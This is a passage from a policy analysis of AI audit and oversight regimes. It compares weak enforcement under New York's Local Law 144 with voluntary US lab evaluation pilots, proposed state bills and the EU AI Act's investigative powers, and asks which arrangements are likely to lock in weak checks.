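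If all 17 were real violations and included the one the department found, the department had detected about 6% of them. At that rate, by the deterrence formula, a violator's loss if caught would have to be at least 16 times its gain to discourage it. Fines start at up to $500 and rise to $1,500 for later violations. Each day of unlawful use counts separately, so fines could add up for an employer that the department catches.

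Relying on complaints made matters worse. Candidates usually learn that software has assessed them only if the employer tells them, so when an employer breaks the notice rule, the people most likely to report it usually don't know they were assessed by software.

The law has built some capacity. A small market of auditors now exists, and researchers have learned a good deal about how such rules fail. But evidence of failure did not quickly lead to a stronger rule. Researchers published the low number of audits in early 2024, and when the comptroller reported almost two years later, the city still used the same narrow definition and the same fines. The comptroller recommended better complaint handling and more active searches for violations. These changes could improve enforcement, but they would not close the gap in the definition.

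Local Law 144 fits the lock-in argument better than the first-step argument, because the regulator did not look for failures and the people the law was meant to protect could rarely see them. But one city law cannot show that weak audit rules usually stay weak, and hiring bias lacks the kind of sudden, visible failure that the Hugging Face incident provided.

### Newer rules and how they could change

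The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the broadest of the new American commitments. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, but the commitments are voluntary. The Accord may spread outside assessment to companies that would otherwise have avoided it. It could also make having an auditor the accepted standard before anyone has settled what an auditor should be able to see.

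California's AB 1405 would regulate auditors rather than the companies they audit. As introduced in 2025, the bill would require auditors to register with the state and would give the public a way to report misconduct. This could help with independence, which the Accord leaves largely to the companies, but registration would not give auditors access to anything. Illinois's SB 315, another new state measure on AI, also has no record of results yet.

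The European Commission has much stronger powers. Under the EU's AI Act, it supervises the developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. It can demand documents, require access to models, including their source code, and evaluate models or appoint independent experts to do so. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

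| Arrangement | What outsiders can see | Who chooses the checker | Penalty | How the terms can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government tests | Unreleased models, often with fewer safeguards | The government, if the company volunteers | None in the agreements | Renegotiation |
| METR at Anthropic | Most of what the company's risk assessors see | Anthropic | None | Anthropic and METR agree |
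| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models, tests and records | OpenAI | None | Transluce asks and OpenAI decides |
| Local Law 144 | Published selection ratios | The employer | $500 to $1,500 per violation | New law or city rules |
| EU AI Act | Documents, models and possibly source code | The Commission | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | The Commission can update some thresholds |

If a developer uses more than 10²⁵ calculations to train a model, the AI Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk and gives the developer extra duties. The Commission can change this threshold as training methods and chips improve, and the change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. The Commission can also apply the extra duties to a model below the threshold. Developers must notify the Commission when a model qualifies, but the Commission does not rely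 entirely on these notifications, whereas New York's regulators largely rely on what developers declare.

These enforcement powers began only in August 2026, so it is too early to judge how well they work. Strong legal powers may still go unused. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, have the right to demand a challenge inspection but have never done so. The Commission will have to compete for specialists with the companies it supervises, and be willing to use its powers against American companies while the US government opposes foreign regulation.

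The power to investigate without a company's permission seems the most useful feature of these arrangements for growing into a stronger regime. The Commission can widen an investigation when it finds something suspicious, while Transluce has to ask OpenAI. The right to report publicly what a company refused is a weaker substitute, but evaluators obtained it without a law. Repeated assessments also help, because comparing one round with the next is the only way to see how METR's access has changed.

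Lock-in is most likely where the party being checked decides whether the rule applies and picks the checker, and no one else can tell when a check is missing. Local Law 144 has all three faults. In the laboratory pilots, the company being checked also picks the checker, but the evaluators are much more likely to notice and publicise a problem than a job applicant who has never heard of the software that rejected her.
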